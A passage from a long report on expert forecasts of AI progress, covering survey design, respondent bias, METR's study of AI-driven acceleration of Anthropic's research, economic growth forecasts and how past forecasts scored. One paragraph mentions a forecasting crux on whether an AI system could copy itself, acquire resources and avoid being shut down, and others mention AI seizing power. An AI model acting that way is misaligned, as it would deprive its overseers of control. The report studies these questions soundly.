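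Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots, and respondents could not choose a future with little or no progress. A list that starts so high may pull people's answers upward. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that someone who expects stagnation can still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Rapid progress on software since then favors Murphy's view of where the scale should begin. But Bouchard is right that one version of a question can't show whether its options influenced the answers. To find out, the institute would have to give a second group a list that starts lower, much as AI Impacts does with its two formats.

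### Very small probabilities

Wording has its largest known effect on estimates of rare disasters. Bouchard cites a survey, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, that asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

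A difference this large would overwhelm any cost-benefit calculation. The €1 billion safety measure described earlier, which would prevent €20 billion of damage, breaks even if the probability of that damage is 5%. At a probability of 1 in 15 million, its expected benefit would be about €1,300.

Murphy argued that the result reflects a special difficulty in measuring low probabilities, not a weakness of surveys in general. This seems right, since few people would think to type 0.00001% into a box that asks for a percentage, while the lightning example prompts them to give very long odds. The result gives no reason to think that a 50% date for HLMI is wrong by a similar factor, but it does cast doubt on small percentages for AI catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. One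 criticism of the method listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is that people who say 5% may mean something far smaller.

### Dates that assume AGI arrives

Readers can also misinterpret the answer to a well-worded question if they overlook a condition attached to it. The median LEAP expert's date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century. Removing that assumption means multiplying the probability of AGI by each date by 80%, the median expert's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives this century.

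If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, the unconditional median falls where the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The Forecasting Research Institute reported 2050 for the 50% point and 2065 for the 75% point, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years later than the conditional one. Someone who thinks AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving this century has no median date before 2100.

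The calculation is exact for one person and only rough for a group, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not be the expert with the median answer to the next. Three invented experts show the difference:

| | AGI this century | AGI by 2050, if it arrives | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Expert B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert C | 100% | 90% | 90% |
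| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own probabilities is 30%. Researchers who have each person's answers can multiply them person by person, but lawmakers usually see only the medians, so they should treat 2057 as an approximation. The HLMI dates are also conditional on nothing seriously disrupting science. A researcher who expects a major war would give a later date without that assumption.

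### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake. One reader, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's (2024) summary of the 2023 results, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

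AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its results on risk don't just reflect who chose to respond. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. A response rate of 10 to 15% is normal for such a long mailing list, and a larger survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%.

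This defense applies less to the dates. The known imbalances among respondents suggest that the published dates are, if anything, too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than people who took theirs in North America, but they responded at only 84% of the average rate. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers have been publishing less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents. Neither effect is likely to shift the dates by decades, but critics who distrust the survey because alarmed people answered it have to explain why the measured biases make the dates later.

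Other surveys select their respondents much more strongly. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, polled the people they had invited. Of these, 59 leading figures in AI safety agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The poll defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That wording is close to the FAOL question, for which researchers had given 2098 fourteen months earlier.

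That 65-year difference has several causes. Automating 90% of jobs is easier than automating all of them, since the last few may be the hardest. AI had also advanced between the two surveys. But the organizers also invited people who had made a career of protecting the world from AGI, and people who think AGI is a century away rarely choose that career. The narrow range of answers suggests this selection had an effect, since half of the group gave dates within five years of each other, while AI researchers' answers differ by decades. Some of these people may have studied the subject more closely than most academics have, so their early date could still be right. Their agreement is weak evidence for it, because few people with other views took part.

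The same pattern appears in estimates of catastrophe. The median among the 59 was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100, against 10% on a similar question for the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event, offering ranges instead of a blank box. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range. The main difference from the AI Impacts survey was that these respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

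Company staff are a harder case because they are informed but not neutral, like the company leaders quoted earlier. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared employees of the AI company Anthropic with American adults. Some 91% of the employees, but 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

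The employees' experience explains part of this. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Someone whose job has changed that much has reason to expect more. But staff may also share their leaders' other reasons for optimism. Neither the survey nor a lawmaker listening to a company witness can separate these influences.

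Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more skeptical than staff of the leading companies that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. In LEAP, by contrast, experts from different professions gave similar forecasts. The interview sample was small, but LEAP also had too few experts from the top companies to rule out such a difference.

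Surveys add to the confusion when they use the same word for different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22% said that such AI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. LEAP's median is 2050, but its definition is far more demanding, so one researcher could consistently give either of those answers to Cybernews and 2050 to LEAP.

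### What an average hides

Even when the question is clear and the sample is good, a single number can hide how opinion is distributed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the main question about extinction or a similar loss of power had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures, and a journalist can report whichever number suits the story. In the 2024 round, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

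Adamczewski found an extreme split in the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL). One large group of researchers thinks machines will almost certainly be able to do every occupation by 2100, and another thinks they almost certainly won't. An average near 50% therefore represents a view that few of them hold.

Averages can also make a group look nearly indifferent when its members give opposite policy advice because they expect AGI at different times. On average, the 59 safety leaders leaned slightly toward devoting less of their community's effort to the danger of AI seizing power for itself. But those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward devoting more, while those who expected it later wanted clearly less.

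Adamczewski recommends replacing the single 50% date with two points on the forecast and a measure of disagreement. When the HLMI and FAOL answers are weighted equally, the median expert in 2023 gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski acknowledges that some of that spread comes from mixing the different versions of the question.

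Researchers disagreed widely even when they answered the same question. Among those asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%, the answer at the 15th percentile was 7 years and the answer at the 85th percentile was 50 years. This 43-year gap is larger than the effect of changing the question's format, which moved the typical date by about 20 years.

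## What experts disagree about in substance

Even with better survey questions, researchers' forecasts would still differ by decades, because they hold different views of how AI will develop. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up AI research so much that progress becomes self-reinforcing, and about how much and how soon AI will change the economy if it becomes extremely capable. Researchers published new evidence on both questions in 2026.

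### AI that improves AI

AI companies build better models by using more computing power and finding better methods. To find better methods, researchers think of ideas, write code and run experiments. If AI does a growing share of that work, each model helps build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, notes that in some economic models, automated research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate.

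Research also gets harder over time, because people use up the easiest ideas first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and the first ten together take under four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much research, the second takes 15 months and the first ten take 33 years. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is one reason well-informed people can expect such different futures.

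Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that it is reasonable to expect by default that AI will keep increasing what researchers can get done as it improves. Extrapolating from recent progress then leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year, but she calls that extrapolation naive because it assumes that nothing gets in the way.

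### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very good AI will change society over decades. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the development of AI methods from their use. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organization's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, and AI affects society mainly through the later ones.

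A model that reads medical scans very well, for example, changes nothing in a hospital until a company builds a product around it, a regulator approves the product, the hospital buys it and the doctors change how they work. Electricity spread in a similar way. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each machine.

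Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so the word is less dismissive than it sounds. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025 and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. But they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They present their account as a worldview and as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities, so it is harder to score than a survey forecast.

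The two accounts are mostly compatible. AI companies might automate their own research within two years while hospitals and factories take thirty years to use the results. AI companies can also adopt AI unusually quickly, because the people who build a model can start using it the day it works. The main disagreement is over whether fast research would produce AI so capable that the usual obstacles to adoption stopped mattering.

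### METR's study of Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders trying to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish. Then Anthropic let METR inspect its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

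The main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic adapted it from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the best scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

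The estimate depends a good deal on which models and tests it includes. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different ways of analyzing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi points out that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded that there was one large jump and no lasting change in pace.

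METR also lists reasons why the index could be misleading. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index could also understate the change, since automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

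A new method can double the pace of AI progress without AI doing much of the research, so a doubling is not by itself a sign of self-improvement. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index, across all companies, rose almost twice as fast in one two-year period as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

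METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of this help consists of assisting human researchers. Anthropic's own figures, reported in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, are consistent with this. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least large chunks of the work for more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, but works fully autonomously on none of the measured parts.

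METR found no obstacle in methods, computing power or data that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it got more information.

Readers can check very little of the report's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The missing evidence includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

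The doubling therefore has better public support than the 80%, because it comes with a stated method and interval, while the 80% is the judgment of a small team that saw evidence nobody else can examine. METR has some independence, since Anthropic could remove evidence but could not change the report's overall conclusions. Those conclusions also differed from what METR's staff first believed, since according to thezvi they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

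Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this situation. The company reaches it when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

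### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than that. In Cotra's example, growth in training computation and better methods each used to add one unit of progress a year. If computation still adds one, methods must add three to double the total from two to four, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

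Better methods need researchers to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Cotra assumes that both matter about equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows only at its usual rate, doubling the pace of progress in methods takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Sustaining that pace for months takes even more, because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Cotra arrives at a roughly tenfold speed-up per researcher, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each calendar day.

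This is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff using the best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. That caution is justified, because people can badly misjudge their own productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* suggests that newer models do speed programmers up.

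Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, changed his mind partly because of these numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, asks what a company would give up to keep such a helpful AI. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that is close to Cotra's:

progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Making researchers seven times faster multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Cutting the computing power for experiments by 91% divides progress by about the same amount. If AI really made a company's researchers seven times faster, the company should therefore prefer losing 90% of that computing power to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would make that choice.

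OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model. By the same formula, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster. The question left out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so 1.3 is too low for the total effect of AI, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. But the gap between estimates of 1.3 times and 12 times shows how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up, and the whole argument depends on it.

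Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out only the computation used to train the final model as an explanation for the acceleration, and not the computation used for experiments along the way. If Anthropic's experimental computation grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), posted six days later, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

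However, Tadepalli infers the growth in experimental computation from what would be sensible for Anthropic. METR saw the company's records, but he did not. The two estimates may also differ partly in how they attribute progress. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused some of the progress that Tadepalli credits to experiments. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how its experimental computation has grown.

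Google DeepMind provides some indirect evidence that AI's help with research is not now the main factor deciding which company leads. Tadepalli notes that its public models had fallen well behind by spring 2026 and have since caught up, although its published results on automating research look more modest than METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI's help mattered most, the company with less of it should have fallen further behind. He concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead with models they have not released.

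### From AI research to everything else

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, its study covers only AI research. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that moved its dates earlier after METR's report, treats building AI that beats top experts at virtually everything as one more research problem, which superhuman AI researchers would solve quickly.

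Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually reject this step. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it takes time however clever the researchers are. An AI can learn within hours whether a change to its training code worked, but to learn whether a new way of teaching reading works, it would have to wait while children were taught that way. Someone who believed in October that progress would stall at this point has no reason to change their mind because of METR's study.

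Tadepalli finds this obstacle plausible but says he has not studied it enough to judge, and the evidence doesn't settle it. AI could reduce its need for real-world data by simulating the world well, or by learning more from each example, as people do. Whether superhuman AI researchers would find such methods quickly is itself a question about AI research, so the two sides tend to assume different answers and still disagree.

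### What capable AI would do to the economy

Economists face a version of the same problem, because a forecast of AI's effect on growth combines a guess about AI with a guess about the economy. In a study that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues designed a survey to separate the two. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

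Each person first forecast economic growth with no assumption about AI. They then gave a probability for each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and forecast growth again for each scenario, assuming it came true. The table shows the median forecasts for annual growth in American gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces.

| | 2025–2029, no assumption | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
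|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even after rapid AI progress, the median economist expects growth to rise by only about one percentage point. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. That would be a large gain, but American growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven diffusion, and like Narayanan and Kapoor, they cited the history of earlier technologies, including electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars.

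Published economic models disagree far more. Karger and colleagues describe one by Daron Acemoglu in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks AI can affect have low value or are hard to automate reliably. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell review models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can replace human labor broadly.

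### Disagreement about progress or about its effects

The Chicago study by Karger and colleagues measured which kind of disagreement matters more. LEAP's researchers had split the spread of the combined forecasts into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. The Chicago study splits each of those again, into a part about how far AI will progress and a part about what the economy would do at a given level of progress.

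In forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress makes up 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about progress itself makes up 0.3%. The other 83.6% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, which makes sense for a five-year growth rate, since a recession could change it whatever happens in AI.

An invented example helps explain why disagreement about AI progress accounts for so little of the disagreement about growth. Each forecaster's overall growth forecast averages what they expect with and without rapid progress, weighted by how likely they think rapid progress is. Suppose everyone expects 2.5% growth without rapid progress.

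| What forecasters A and B believe | A's forecast | B's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect 3.5% growth after rapid progress; A gives it a 10% chance, B 30% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.2 points |
| Both give rapid progress a 20% chance; A expects 3% growth after it, B 10% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.4 points |
| Both expect 20% growth after rapid progress; A gives it a 10% chance, B 30% | 4.25% | 7.75% | 3.5 points |

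When people expect rapid progress to add only a point of growth, it hardly matters whether they think it likely, but it matters a great deal when they expect it to transform the economy, as in the last row. The 0.3% therefore partly reflects the modest effects most respondents expect. It does not mean that they agree about AI, since the middle half of AI experts put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 16.5% to 60%.

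The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. By Karger and colleagues' account, he argued that forecasters largely agree about the economics but differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. On this reading, Acemoglu and the researchers who model explosive growth could accept each other's reasoning, because his estimate concerns what he considers realistic near-term AI, while their models assume AI that can automate research and production.

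The survey is better evidence about what experts believe, since it asked the same people about the same scenarios. But its design probably makes disagreement about progress look smaller than it is. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, and the first growth forecast covers the five years before that, so rapid progress has almost no time to affect growth. Karger and colleagues draw the same conclusion about long-run outcomes, which progress does have time to affect, but those forecasts have a different problem. Two people can imagine the same AI in 2030 and very different AI in 2045. Because the scenarios stop at 2030, Karger and colleagues count that difference as a disagreement about economic effects, although Cunningham would call it a disagreement about AI.

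Karger and colleagues state several other limits. They capped growth forecasts at 10% to keep extreme answers from dominating the variance. Some experts had forecast much higher growth, so the cap hides part of the disagreement with people who expect explosive growth. About 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, but weighting for experience and region changed the growth forecasts by only small to moderate amounts. The other groups were too small to weight, so their results describe only the people who answered.

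The survey also closed in February 2026, before METR's study. That study could have changed respondents' views of how likely the rapid scenario is, but it contains little that would change their views of that scenario's effects. An economist who expects 3.5% growth after rapid progress because companies reorganize slowly can accept all of METR's findings and keep that forecast.

### What would change people's minds

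If experts could agree on what evidence would settle an argument, lawmakers could wait for that evidence or pay someone to collect it. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such evidence in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the skeptics.

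The participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The institute wanted questions that would be resolved by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, but neither group moved much towards the other.

One of the best cruxes the researchers found was whether independent evaluators would report, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap on average.

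Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They were also close on the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years. The skeptics put it at 30% and the worried group at 40%. The skeptics mostly doubted that capable AI would gain control over the physical world so soon, and expected people to have time to respond. Like the Chicago study, the project traced much of the disagreement to what happens after capable AI exists.

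The group was small, and the institute chose its members because they disagreed. They also had to predict what evidence would change their minds, which is hard to do. Some people did change their minds after METR's report, which suggests that some experts respond to evidence more than the project implies, at least on the narrower question of how fast AI research is progressing.

### Which rules depend on the answers

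If AI is speeding up AI research, the most urgent rules are those for what a handful of companies do before they release a model. Anthropic's employees reported their largest productivity gains from models that the public could not use, so a law that applies only on release would apply too late. The EU AI Act's threshold for training computation would also fail to cover the speedup if METR is right about its causes. Regulators would need to know how quickly a company's internal models are improving and how much of the research AI is doing. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish some of this information, including the share of research that AI leads and the computing power that goes into research.

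The cause of the speed-up affects which limits would work. Tadepalli argues that if experiments drive much of the speed-up, governments should favor limits on computing power for research. If AI labor matters more, regulators would also have to watch how companies use their own models, which is harder to check from outside than the size of a data center.

If AI's gains in AI research spread slowly to other fields, dangers will arrive unevenly. Skills that a computer can test quickly, such as programming and breaking into networks, would probably improve first, so governments would need cybersecurity rules before experts agree about general superintelligence. If the gains spread quickly, regulators of medicine, finance and weapons would face very capable AI at about the same time and have little chance to learn from one another.

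For labor and tax policy, the second question matters more. If the economists are right about diffusion, governments will probably see the effects build up in employment and wage figures in time to respond. If the explosive-growth models are right, a tax system that relies on wages could lose much of its base within a few years.

AI may be hardest for a democracy to govern if research advances quickly but the technology spreads slowly through the economy. Most voters would see little change in their jobs or public services, and employment figures would look normal, while a few companies gained abilities that no regulator had tested. Legislators would have to act on evidence from inside those companies, and much of that evidence may be withheld from the public, as METR's report shows.

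## How well past forecasts have done

A lawmaker who hears conflicting forecasts might prefer the forecasters who have been right so far, and enough predictions about AI can now be checked to make this possible. Experts have usually underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and programming, sometimes by years. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI's wider effects, and most of their forecasts about jobs and growth cannot be checked before 2030.

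### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute picked seven of the most important unsolved problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. The median expert said 60%, according to Murphy and colleagues. A quarter said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

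By the end of November 2026, AI had been used to produce proofs for two Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an unreleased model that the equations for fluid motion allow a smooth flow to break down within a finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified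 the proof as correct in a statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026).

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
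|---|---|---|
| 81% | (1 − 0.81)² | 0.04 |
| 60% | (1 − 0.60)² | 0.16 |
| 30% | (1 − 0.30)² | 0.49 |

By this measure the median expert did better than a coin toss, and the most doubtful quarter did much worse. But the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years would be about 6% a year, and even an 81% chance only about 10%. So nearly everyone on the panel should have been surprised that it happened so soon, including those who thought it would probably happen eventually.

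People much closer to the work were surprised too. OpenAI started its model on all six remaining problems only a week before it published the proof, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Nobody can score that remark, because it is compatible with a proof the following month and with no proof at all.

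### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, and forecasts about them are easy to score because each one produces a number. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

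Forecasters did underestimate progress, but the benchmark makes their error look larger than it was. The problem set behind that score has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A jump from three to five is less dramatic than a jump from one to five, though the median forecast for 2026 was still only about two problems.

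The panel's forecast for FrontierMath also looks too low. The problems in its first three tiers are like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on them by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The median member of the public expected 50%. By the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The question stays open until 2030, but systems that can settle Millennium Prize problems are unlikely to fail a quarter of these. If such systems do score above 75%, the experts expected that score years too late, and the public's forecast was further off.

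Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject specialists and superforecasters, who earned that name mainly by predicting political events, made predictions about long-term dangers to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Both groups also forecast AI's progress on some benchmarks. When the institute checked the results in September 2025, it found that both had underestimated progress on three of them: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

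### What 421 people expected of 2025

Some forecasters have not been too cautious about benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so they expected much faster progress than LEAP's experts did. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

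| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
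| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of these forecasts were less bold than the starting scores make them look, because OpenAI announced its o3 model at about the time the survey opened, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. Even so, the group was nearly right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two and badly wrong only on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend in Cybench scores, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

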